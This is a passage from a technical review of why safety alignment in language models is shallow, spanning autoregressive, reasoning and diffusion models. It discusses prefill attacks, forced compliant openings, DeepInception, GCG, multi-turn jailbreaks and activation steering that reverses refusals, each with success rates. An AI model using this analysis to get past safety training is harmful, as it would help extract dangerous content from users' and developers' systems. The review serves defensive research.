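| Complies, harmless | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |

The harm information at the two tokens is

$$I_1=0.9\times0.08^2+0.1\times0.72^2=0.0576$$

$$I_2=0.08\times0.2^2+0.02\times0.8^2=0.016$$

The total variance is 0.0736, and the first token settles 78% of it.

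A real model showed a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues had a Llama model without their extra training write COMPLY or REFUSE before each reply, and sampled twelve replies to each harmful request. About two-thirds of the few samples that switched to COMPLY were harmful, compared with almost none of those that began with REFUSE.

### The training signal at each token

Young assumes that training minimises

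$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the pressure against harm and the KL term keeps the model close to its base version. The gradient of expected harm, which shows how each parameter affects it, splits into one term per position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Bigl[\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(v(t),\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

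The second quantity in the covariance is the direction that makes the drawn token more likely. Training therefore discourages tokens that go with higher expected harm. If every next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the reward does not favor any token. Changes in expected harm at other positions drop out of the formula, because earlier changes are already fixed when the model draws token $t$ and later ones average to zero.

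In the example, let $p$ be the probability of complying and $q$ the probability that a compliant reply turns harmful, so the expected harm is $pq$. The model sets these probabilities through raw scores called logits. Raising the logit for complying increases expected harm at a rate of $p(1-p)q=0.072$. For the harmful second token, the rate is $pq(1-q)=0.016$, so the first token's training signal is 4.5 times as strong. A third token that couldn't affect the harm would get no training signal.

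The *harm horizon* is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens fully determine the final score. It is 2 in the example. Beyond the horizon, both $I_t$ and the gradient of expected harm are zero (Young's zero-gradient theorem). Where $I_t$ is small but not zero, the gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$. For small $\lambda$, the trained model's divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. Young therefore predicts that the divergence profile will follow harm information. If the first few tokens usually determine whether a reply is harmful, the profile should fall steeply after them, as it does in Qi and colleagues' measurements.

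In the example, the second token's signal is weak mainly because only one reply in ten complies at the first token. Suppose training cuts compliance to 1% before $q$ changes much. The second token's signal then falls to 0.0016, and total harm falls from 8% to 0.8%. But if an attacker forces the compliant opening, the reply is still harmful 80% of the time. A model can therefore become much safer in ordinary use and remain just as vulnerable to a prefill, even though the harm horizon lies beyond the forced text.

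### Harm information and the hazard of onset

Harm information measures when harm is decided, while the hazard of onset measures when it appears. In the example, the first token settles 78% of the variance but has a hazard of zero. If refusals are complete by then, the second token settles only the remaining 22% but has a hazard of 0.8.

The two curves are much closer when harm comes without warning. Suppose that nothing in a reply predicts its first harmful token, any harmful content makes the score 1, and every reply runs to a length limit $L$. Then

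$$I_t=\frac{h(t)\,S(L)^2}{S(t)}$$

With a constant hazard of 0.1% per token and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the last token carries about 2.7 times as much harm information as the first. On Young's account, training would then act slightly more on late tokens. Scoring whole replies therefore makes alignment shallow only if the opening also predicts what follows, as it does when a model starts nearly all its refusals with the same few words.

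Young reports no measurements of harm information, which would be easy to overestimate. If a researcher estimated $v(t)$ from 30 sampled continuations at each position and the true value stayed at 0.5, random error alone would add about 0.017 to each squared change. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 1.7, although the true total can't exceed 0.25, the maximum variance of a score that is always 0 or 1. Multiplying the estimated changes from two independent batches, instead of squaring one estimate, would remove this bias.

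### Where Young's assumptions fail

The zero-gradient theorem applies only when no possible continuation could change the score. Language models give every token some probability, so a reply that opens with "Sure" could still become a refusal. Therefore, few real replies will have an exact horizon before any harmful text appears.

Once a reply contains harmful text, whether training can still affect later tokens depends on how the judge scores a reply that stops early. If any harmful content gets the maximum harm score, a model that stops after its first dangerous instruction scores no better than one that continues, so the reward can't teach it to stop. If the judge gave partial instructions a lower harm score than complete ones, the reward could still teach the model to stop. The rules for judging mixed replies therefore affect what a model learns as well as how researchers measure it.

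Before the horizon, a weak signal can still have a large effect. If training could set every probability freely, the best solution would multiply the base probability of each complete reply by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. With the two-token example as the base model and $\lambda=3$, compliance falls from 10% to 2.6%, and the chance that a compliant reply turns harmful falls from 80% to 17%. The fully trained model would therefore resist a forced compliant opening fairly well. The rarity of compliant replies weakens both the harm signal and the KL penalty at the second token by the same factor.

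Young's claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality" therefore holds only beyond the horizon. Before the horizon, a model could stay vulnerable simply because training ended too soon for it to sample enough compliant replies.

In the same solution, the divergence profile depends heavily on which replies researchers measure. Averaged over the trained model's own replies, the divergence is 0.042 at the first token and 0.024 at the second. On replies forced to comply, it is 0.93 at the second token. Young's prediction is about averages over the trained model's own replies, but Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers from another model, where openings that the trained model rarely produces count in full. The decline they found therefore doesn't directly confirm Young's formula.

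The formula also assumes light training pressure, but real safety training moves a model far from its base version, as shown by the gap in harmful replies between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B.

The simplest version of the theory also gives each position its own parameters, but a real model shares parameters across positions. When Young drops this assumption, changes aimed at the first token also alter predictions at later ones, so late divergence can be above zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the work on base-favoured tokens, reports a value of about 0.5, which fits this result. But Young predicts that these late changes don't affect safety, so deep into harmful text the aligned model is no more likely than the base model to switch to a refusal.

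Two results count against that prediction. In the decoding experiment by Bach and colleagues, the differences that remained after a forced opening favoured safe replies. Ma and colleagues trained one set of models with a reward that depended only on whether the COMPLY or REFUSE label was correct and whether any reply followed it. The label nearly determined the reward, so it marked an almost exact horizon. Yet when they forced COMPLY on the trained Llama model, its replies were about as safe as when it chose the label itself.

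The model could hardly have learned from the reward to write safe replies after a wrong label. Learning to recognise harmful intent probably also changed how it wrote the rest of the reply, through the shared parameters. This is consistent with the theorem, which defines harm by whatever the reward measures, but it shows that changes beyond the reward's horizon can matter for safety.

However, the extra protection was limited. In another test, they forced the reply to begin with REFUSE, followed by the start of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model remained fairly safe when the harmful passage was short, but became less safe as the passage got longer. Training helped Qwen3 only slightly.

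### Refusals that the base model can already finish

Young's gradient formula applies when a model learns from its own sampled replies. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* instead analyses two methods that use fixed examples. Supervised fine-tuning makes example refusals more likely, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one.

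The paper's central assumption, *autoregressive consistency*, is that a base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a training reply is under way. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon$$

Fine-tuning raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Late refusal tokens therefore change the model little, because the earlier words make them easy to predict. After "I cannot fulfill your", for example, the base model may give "request" a probability of 99%, so $1-p$ is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for an opening word that the model considers 1% likely.

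The paper's theorem extends this to many training steps. If the base model satisfies the assumption, the steps are small, and predictions change smoothly with the parameters, then late tokens contribute little to the gradient throughout training, and the final model's late predictions stay close to the base model's. The permitted step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, which caps the total distance that training can move the model, so the theorem describes light training, as Young's formula does for small $\lambda$.

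To check the assumption, the researchers took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, and measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. For both kinds of reply, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers took this as evidence for a weaker form of the assumption, because the same thing can be said in many ways.

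A probability of 0.5 is too low for the theorem to explain much, because the push on a token is then 0.5, half the maximum. The average push is also 0.5 if the model is certain of half the tokens and gives the others almost no probability. These measurements support the claim that the push is weaker at later positions, but not that it nearly disappears.

Much of the training signal on late tokens may still be irrelevant to safety if it only makes one wording of a refusal more likely than another. A better test would group continuations by meaning and measure how often the base model keeps refusing. Qi and colleagues came close to this test by forcing base models to begin their replies with a refusal phrase. The models rarely gave harmful replies after the longest phrase.

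A simpler reason why refusal examples don't protect against prefills is that they contain no harmful openings. Even a strong training signal at token 50 of a refusal would mostly teach the model how to continue a refusal. DPO does include harmful replies, but it trains the model to make them less likely without showing it how to turn back partway through one.

The paper also found that a disturbance well into a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful. This suggests that safety depends on what the most recent text makes likely to come next, as well as on how far into the reply training has had an effect.

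### Refusal as a state that a reply cannot leave

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of how deep alignment should go. It models a reply as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Refusal is an *absorbing* state, meaning that a reply can't leave it.

They model training as a series of shrinking additions to the probability of staying in a refusal state. If each addition is $\gamma$ times the previous one, their theorem gives the number of training steps $T$ needed to bring this probability within $\delta$ of 1:

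$$T>\frac{\ln\bigl(\delta(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{\ln\gamma}-1$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to 65 steps. In their example, a refusing reply initially has a 70% chance of continuing to refuse. The first two steps raise this to 77.3% and then 83.9%. But if we continue the calculation, the computed probability passes 100% at the sixth step and reaches 143% by the 65th. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the values can grow too large, and rescale them in their numerical experiments.

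In a simulated chain with four states, the chance of leaving the refusal state fell from about 75% to below 1% over 50 steps. The simulation directly increased the chance of staying, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model has the same effect.

The main assumption, that a refusal is absorbing, also fails in real replies. It holds only once the reply has ended, because the model sometimes refuses and then complies later in the same reply.

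A language model is a Markov chain if the state is the entire text so far. But the number of possible texts is enormous, and every new token changes the state, so a reply can't stay in one state. Grouping texts into "refusing" and "answering" makes the chain manageable, but the chance of leaving a refusal then depends on details the groups leave out, such as the request and how the refusal began.

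The theorem is also only loosely linked to depth. Kao and colleagues number the refusal states and treat the highest number that meets their conditions as the greatest safe depth. The conditions don't use the order of the states, so renumbering the states could change that depth.

The experiments on real models tested a theory-based training method that rotates the order of phrases in the training examples so that refusals appear at different positions. Gemma 2B's average safety score, as judged by the small model Llama 3.2 1B, was 0.35 without alignment, 0.46 with refusals placed at random depths, and 0.61 with rotation. The published version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports improvements across six models. These results suggest that varying the position of refusals helps, but scores for whole replies can't show whether refusal behaves like an absorbing state.

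### Training that reaches later tokens

Training can escape Young's result if it creates a signal at later positions that doesn't depend on the final harm score. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples do this by showing the model a refusal after harmful text. Young proposes a more general version, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(R\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

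Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful texts, and $R$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that could begin a refusal. The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ (at most 1) reduces it at later positions. The penalty is large when the model is unlikely to produce a recovery token.

If training can set each probability freely, the penalty multiplies the odds of a recovery token beyond the harm horizon by $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$. Suppose the base model would produce a recovery token with probability 1% at every position in a harmful text. With $\mu=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty would raise this to 60% at token 1 but 6% at token 100. Setting $\gamma=1$ would give 60% at every token, but the total divergence from the base model would then grow with the length of the reply. If the base probability were one in a million, raising it to 50% would take a penalty strength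 of 13.8.

Young doesn't test the penalty on a real model, and the choice of recovery tokens would matter. A model could learn to produce "I" without refusing, because the token can begin "I would start by" as well as "I can't help with that".

Bach and colleagues also train on late positions, but they explain shallow alignment differently, arguing that the training signal weakens later in a reply because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier text. This is not convincing as a general rule, because in supervised training each token has its own loss, which passes through the same number of layers at every position.

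The method uses harmful replies as training text and penalises tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the changes made by alignment. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proposes training the model to recover from harmful text anywhere in a reply. At each step, the method selects the position from which the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text. With disturbances of 25 to 100 tokens, 2.7% to 5.9% of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded after this training, compared with 18.4% to 34.3% after recovery training that covered only the start of the reply. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no listed refusal phrase, so some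 of these attacks may have produced harmless text.

All the theories predict that adding a signal at later positions will help, so these results don't show which explanation is right. A more revealing experiment would use reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model that differ only in the scoring rule. The first copy's judge would give the maximum harm score to any harmful content, and the second copy's judge would give a lower score to replies that stop early. Young's theory predicts that the second copy will learn more at late positions. Autoregressive consistency gives no reason to expect a difference, because the base model's predictions are the same for both copies.

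## Reasoning models and diffusion models

The models discussed so far write the reply from left to right and write nothing before it, so the tenth token in the reply is also the tenth token generated. This is not true of reasoning models or diffusion models. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so positions can be counted from the start of either one. A diffusion language model fills in its reply in no fixed order, so it may finalize token 50 before token 3.

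### Where to start counting in a reasoning model

In a reasoning model, the answer can start thousands of tokens after the thinking does. If users see only the answer, the count for the onset of harm should start at the answer's first token. But the count has to start with the thinking to show when the model settles on refusing, because a count from the answer would miss passages in the thinking that override a refusal or recast the request as acceptable. These passages typically come early in the trace, according to *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces.

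Traces vary so much in length that researchers often rescale each one to run from 0% to 100%. This hides absolute length, as it does for onsets given as fractions of a reply, and it can also change the shape of a curve. If a model always settles on refusing at token 100, that point is halfway through a 200-token trace but 5% of the way through a 2,000-token one. An average over many traces of different lengths would therefore show a gradual decision, even though the decision in each trace is sudden.

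The percentage of a reasoning trace completed can't serve as the time axis for a hazard, because nobody knows where the 20% mark falls until the trace has ended. It is safer to count tokens from the start of the thinking and treat the switch to the answer as a separate event. A second count, backwards from the end of the thinking, helps with analyzing events in its last few tokens.

### Predicting refusal before any visible thinking

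Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a model's final decision can already be predicted at the first token of its thinking. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and generated one reply to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the result from the model's activations at that token.

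The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activations rather than the word. Probes on the prompt were weak until the last few positions, where they improved sharply.

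Even when a probe at the first token has a high AUROC, the thinking can still affect whether the model refuses, because AUROC compares different prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only recognises which half a prompt belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90, yet its prediction is wrong for one run in ten. No probe at the first token could do better, since the activations there depend only on the prompt and that token. Two runs of the same prompt that both start with "Okay" have identical activations at that point, even if only one ends in a refusal.

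To see how much the outcome could still change later in the trace, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. After each cut, they made the model answer immediately, and repeated this eight times. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged below 0.2 at the 20% cut for every model. If all the prefixes were alike, a value of 0.2 would mean that about 6% of answers went against the majority.

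This is weaker evidence than it looks for the paper's conclusion that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the thinking. There are two refusal probabilities to consider after $k$ thinking tokens:

$$q_{\text{stop}}(k)=\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid \text{first } k \text{ tokens, then answer at once})$$

$$q_{\text{go}}(k)=\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid \text{first } k \text{ tokens, then keep thinking})$$

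Ri and colleagues measured how much a model's answers disagree with each other when its thinking is cut off at the same point. This measure can miss a change in refusal between points. A model that always refuses when interrupted 20% of the way through its thinking, but always complies when it finishes, would show zero disagreement at both points.

In other experiments, they sampled 32 replies per prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome differed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. In three models, thinking tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless requests, while in GPT-OSS-20B it tended to increase refusals of both. Thinking therefore didn't make any model consistently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

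They also looked at swings in the text of the thinking, from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing. The researchers sampled 100 immediate answers before each swing and 100 after it. For 71% to 92% of swings, depending on the model, the refusal rate did not change significantly. About three-quarters of all swings came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Some of the others may have had small effects that went undetected, because samples of this size would usually miss a shift from 50% to 60%. Swings that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text.

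### Letting the model think again from each sentence

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, come closer to measuring $q_{\text{go}}$. They first checked whether the chain of thought matters at all. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five chains and then five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). These are the average standard deviations of the scores:

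| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from a single chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Answers from the same chain agree more than a prompt's answers do overall, which suggests that the chain influences the outcome. But part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. Within the chain that produced the odd answer it is 0.40, and within the other four chains it is zero, so the average within chains is 0.08. One stray answer can thus more than halve the standard deviation without showing that the chain had any effect. This could explain much of the difference for the first three models, but GPT-OSS-20B's fall of over 90% is too large to explain this way.

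The researchers then looked for the sentence at which the outcome becomes fixed. For each model, they chose 32 prompts for which different chains led to opposite outcomes but answers from the same chain nearly always agreed. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model finish its reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it became fixed more gradually. However, both curves use rescaled sentence positions, so the change would look more gradual in a model with shorter chains because its first sentence takes up more of the scale.

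Small differences in wording could change the score sharply. For a request about identity theft, one opening sentence described someone asking the model how to commit it, and all 15 continuations scored 0. Another described the model trying to figure out how someone might commit it, and the continuations averaged 0.98. Forcing the same two sentences on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher, gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00.

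GPT-OSS-20B appears in both studies, and the results are compatible. Its scores barely vary between runs for a typical prompt, so a probe can predict most outcomes before the model starts reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked atypical prompts, where the outcome depends on which chain of thought the model writes. Their finding that the outcome emerges gradually during GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning applies to those prompts and may not hold for others.

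Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found further causal evidence that the decision to refuse depends partly on the written chain of thought. They steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal by altering its activations. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. Letting the model write a new chain under steering raised the figure to 94%, and the new chain alone retained 48% of this effect after the steering stopped.

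### Two refusal scores that fall at opposite ends

Other researchers track an internal refusal score across the thinking. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In poorly aligned models, the score climbed, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the thinking. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Better aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. (Their 0–100 scale includes the prompt, so its 20% mark is not the same point as in Ri and colleagues' work.)

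The probe may score high before the cliff because it recognises harmful topics, rather than because the model is about to refuse. The researchers trained it on refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal always occurred together. They also trained it only at the final token, so its scores in the middle of the thinking are hard to interpret.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) shows in a small experiment that a medical model can recognise harm without refusing. Of the 14 requests the model refused, 11 produced signs of safety concern while it was still reading them, but only 5 produced signs of refusal at that stage. All 14 produced signs of refusal once the model was generating. In another six cases, the model raised the same concerns but then complied, with no sign of refusal in its output.

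The cliff itself is less likely to be a flaw in the probe, because the same procedure found almost no drop in better aligned models. Yin and colleagues also disabled the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that lowered the score most, about 3% of the total, which cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. Stopping the thinking early made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that thinking makes most models more compliant.

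Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the opposite end of the thinking. They took refusal directions $v_l$ from an ordinary chat model in the same family and measured how strongly the reasoning model's activations $h_{l,t}$ point along them, averaged over its $L$ layers:

$$S_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

The reasoning model and the chat model had fairly similar scores while reading harmful prompts. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score dropped sharply, while the chat model's stayed high. The gap between the models widened by 189% of the average score for the Llama pair, but by only 20% for the smaller Qwen pair.

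Some of this drop probably reflects how reasoning traces begin. The reasoning models nearly always opened with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused, while chat models tend to open a refusal with "I'm sorry". R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score also dropped on harmless prompts. An agreeable first word is therefore a poor sign that a reasoning model will comply, although it often does indicate compliance in a chat model.

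The opening still has a strong causal effect. When the researchers forced the thinking to begin with the word "Safety", the ASR on a set of harmful prompts fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better. The researchers did not try the same word later in the thinking, so the experiment doesn't show that the first position is special. Some of the benefit may also come from making the model more cautious in general. When Ri and colleagues began Olmo-3-7B-Think's thinking with a sentence about putting safety first, its ASR fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

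The two internal scores conflict, since both studies include the same two DeepSeek distillations. One score falls sharply as the thinking begins, while the other rises during the thinking and falls sharply as it ends. They can't both measure how likely the model is to refuse. Resampling could resolve the conflict by having the model continue from just before and just after each drop and counting the refusals. If the refusal rate stays the same across a drop, the score reflects something else, such as the form of the words. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B favour an early decision, because a cliff at the end of the thinking can do little to change an outcome already fixed by the first sentence. But they tested prompts with unusually variable outcomes, and the cliff may matter more on other prompts.

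### Why diffusion models need a clock in steps

A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of masks, which are placeholders for tokens. At each denoising step, it predicts a token for every position at once. The software then replaces some of the masks with their predicted tokens, and the model predicts the rest again using the new tokens as context. This continues until no masks remain.

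The hazard at position $t$ describes replies that have reached $t$ without harm, which makes sense only if the model writes earlier positions first. In a diffusion model, harmful text at position 80 may already be in place when the model chooses the token at position 10, and may influence that choice. An analyst can still find the first harmful position in the finished reply, but a hazard curve over positions would no longer describe how the reply came about. The event has to be dated by the step $s$ at which the software commits a token:

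$$h(s)=\Pr(\text{first harmful token committed at step } s\mid \text{none committed earlier})$$

Counting denoising steps has its own difficulties. The software can commit a harmful token and a refusal token in the same step, so the analyst needs a rule for ties. A judge may struggle to read a reply that is still half masked. The number of steps is also adjustable. A 128-token reply averages two tokens per step with 64 steps, but only one with 128. Studies therefore need to report the total number of steps and how many tokens each one commits. Some systems generate a reply in blocks, so both the block and the step matter. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, tracks how harmful the tokens are as denoising progresses within the first block.

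### Separating early steps from early positions

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Refusal words therefore usually emerge early in both the generation process and the text, much as they do in ordinary language models.

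To separate the two, the researchers placed a phrase at different positions in a 128-token reply before denoising began. The phrase was always in place from the first step, so only its position varied. They used a refusal for the base models and an agreement to give steps for the aligned ones:

| ASR | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
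| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA aligned, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream aligned, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

In LLaDA, a phrase three-quarters of the way through the reply still had a large effect. This could not happen in a model that writes from left to right, because the text before the phrase would already be finished. Wang and colleagues conclude that text the model settles early matters wherever it appears in the reply. They call this shallow-step alignment, after the shallow alignment of ordinary models. The claim fits LLaDA better than Dream, where most of the effect had gone by token 96.

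A second experiment varied the step at which the software committed "sorry" or "can't" if either was the leading prediction at any position. In the base models, this lowered the ASR most at the earliest steps, and the benefit faded after about step 8. Selection may explain part of this decline, because the intervention only happens if a refusal word is still leading at that step, and the replies that meet this condition at step 32 may differ from those that meet it at step 2. Reporting how many replies the intervention changed at each step, and the result for those replies alone, would help separate the effect of timing from that of selection.

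### Refusals that appear but are never committed

Replies that ended up unsafe usually showed signs of refusal during generation. Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 positions of the aligned models' replies and recorded a signal whenever a token from a list of refusal tokens became the top prediction. They also measured persistence, the longest run of steps before a position was filled in which the refusal tokens' combined probability stayed above a threshold.

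| Replies | Signal appeared | Refusal token committed | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The signal's appearance barely distinguishes safe replies from unsafe ones, while commitment does so almost perfectly. The weak result for appearance is less surprising given how broad the token lists are. Dream's list includes "really" and "information", either of which could be the top-ranked token at some position even when a refusal is unlikely.

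The gap in persistence is also hard to interpret because the count for a position stops when the software commits a token there. If unsafe replies fill their opening positions with agreeable words sooner, their refusal signals have less time to persist, even if they were no weaker at first. An analyst could address this with survival methods, treating refusal tokens and all other tokens as competing outcomes at each position and estimating how the hazard of each depends on the current strength of the signal.

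Wang and colleagues used their finding to design a decoding rule that commits a refusal token early if its signal stays strong for three consecutive steps and outweighs the signal for compliance. On HarmBench, the rule cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. These gains are modest given that nearly all unsafe replies contained some refusal signal. Many of those signals were probably too weak or brief to trigger the rule. Accuracy on maths problems and news classification barely changed, but neither test measures whether the rule causes more refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

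Training can also cover both token position and denoising stage. *A2D* (2025) masks random positions in harmful replies at random stages of denoising and trains the model to put an end-of-response token in each masked position. The model therefore learns to stop from many partly written replies, wherever the harmful text appears.

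## What safety metrics resolved by position reveal

Wang and colleagues tracked refusal signals in diffusion models. In models that generate text from left to right, next-token scores provide a similar signal, showing how close a model came to refusing even when it complied. Park and colleagues built a method on these scores, Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), to find differences between attacks that the attack success rate (ASR) does not show.

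### Following refusal words through a reply

TLO uses two fixed lists of English words and phrases. One has 26 entries that signal refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", and the other has 21 that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At each step, the method averages the ten highest scores among the tokens from each list and takes the difference:

$$m_t=\mu_{\text{comply}}(t)-\mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

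When this margin is negative, refusal words lead. The crossing time is the first step at which that happens:

$$C=\min\{t\ge 1 : m_t<0\}$$

If refusal words never lead before the reply ends, $C$ is right-censored. The method also computes a margin, $m_0$, after the model has read the prompt but before it writes anything.

A margin of 3 may mean something different in each model, so Park and colleagues calibrate it:

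$$\mathrm{RP}=\frac{m_{\text{success}}-m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{benign}}-m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

The three terms are the average margins for successful attacks, for all harmful requests under the same attack, and for harmless requests written in the attack's format. A value of 0 means that successful attacks have the same average margin as all harmful requests, and 1 means that they have the same average margin as harmless ones. Under DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, Llama's margin before the reply averaged 4.43 for harmful requests and 6.50 for harmless ones, and successful attacks were 0.35 of the way from the first figure to the second. When the margin was averaged over the reply instead, they were 0.84 of the way, so they resembled harmless requests much more once the model had started writing.

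The calibration shrinks differences when ASR is high. The average for harmful requests includes the successes, so the top of the fraction equals

$$(1-\mathrm{ASR})\,(m_{\text{success}}-m_{\text{failure}})$$

At an attack success rate (ASR) of 55%, 45% of the gap between successes and failures remains, but at 80% only 20% does. A value near zero under a very successful attack is therefore not evidence that its successes and failures looked alike. Comparisons are fairest between attacks with similar ASRs.

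The study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The three attacks were DeepInception, GCG (which adds an optimised string to the prompt) and a multi-turn attack that uses three turns to make the topic seem normal before asking for anything harmful. The study ran 60 harmful prompts on each of the 12 combinations of model and attack.

Nine pairs of attack-model combinations had ASRs within five percentage points of each other. Park and colleagues treated the calibrated margins before and during the reply as coordinates and found a median distance of 0.57 between the members of a pair. One of the largest distances was 1.01 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.35), between DeepInception on Llama, with an ASR of 55.0%, and GCG on Mistral, with 56.7%. However, the distance combines two averages, so it doesn't show when the members of a pair differed.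 A test of early stopping provides better evidence on that.

### Stopping a reply after five tokens

The test used a simple rule. If refusal words had not led at any of the first five steps, the software stopped the reply and substituted a standard refusal. This cut the overall ASR from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended on the attack:

| Attack | ASR without the rule | ASR with the rule |
|---|---|---|
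| DeepInception | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Multi-turn | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule depends only on the crossing time, so these results also show when refusal words first led in the successful attacks. The rule stopped 28 of Llama's 33 harmful replies under DeepInception, so refusal words had not led in the first five tokens of those 28. It stopped only 2 of Mistral's 34 under GCG. Although the two attack success rates are nearly equal, a defence that checks for missing refusal signals in the first five tokens would work well only for Llama under DeepInception.

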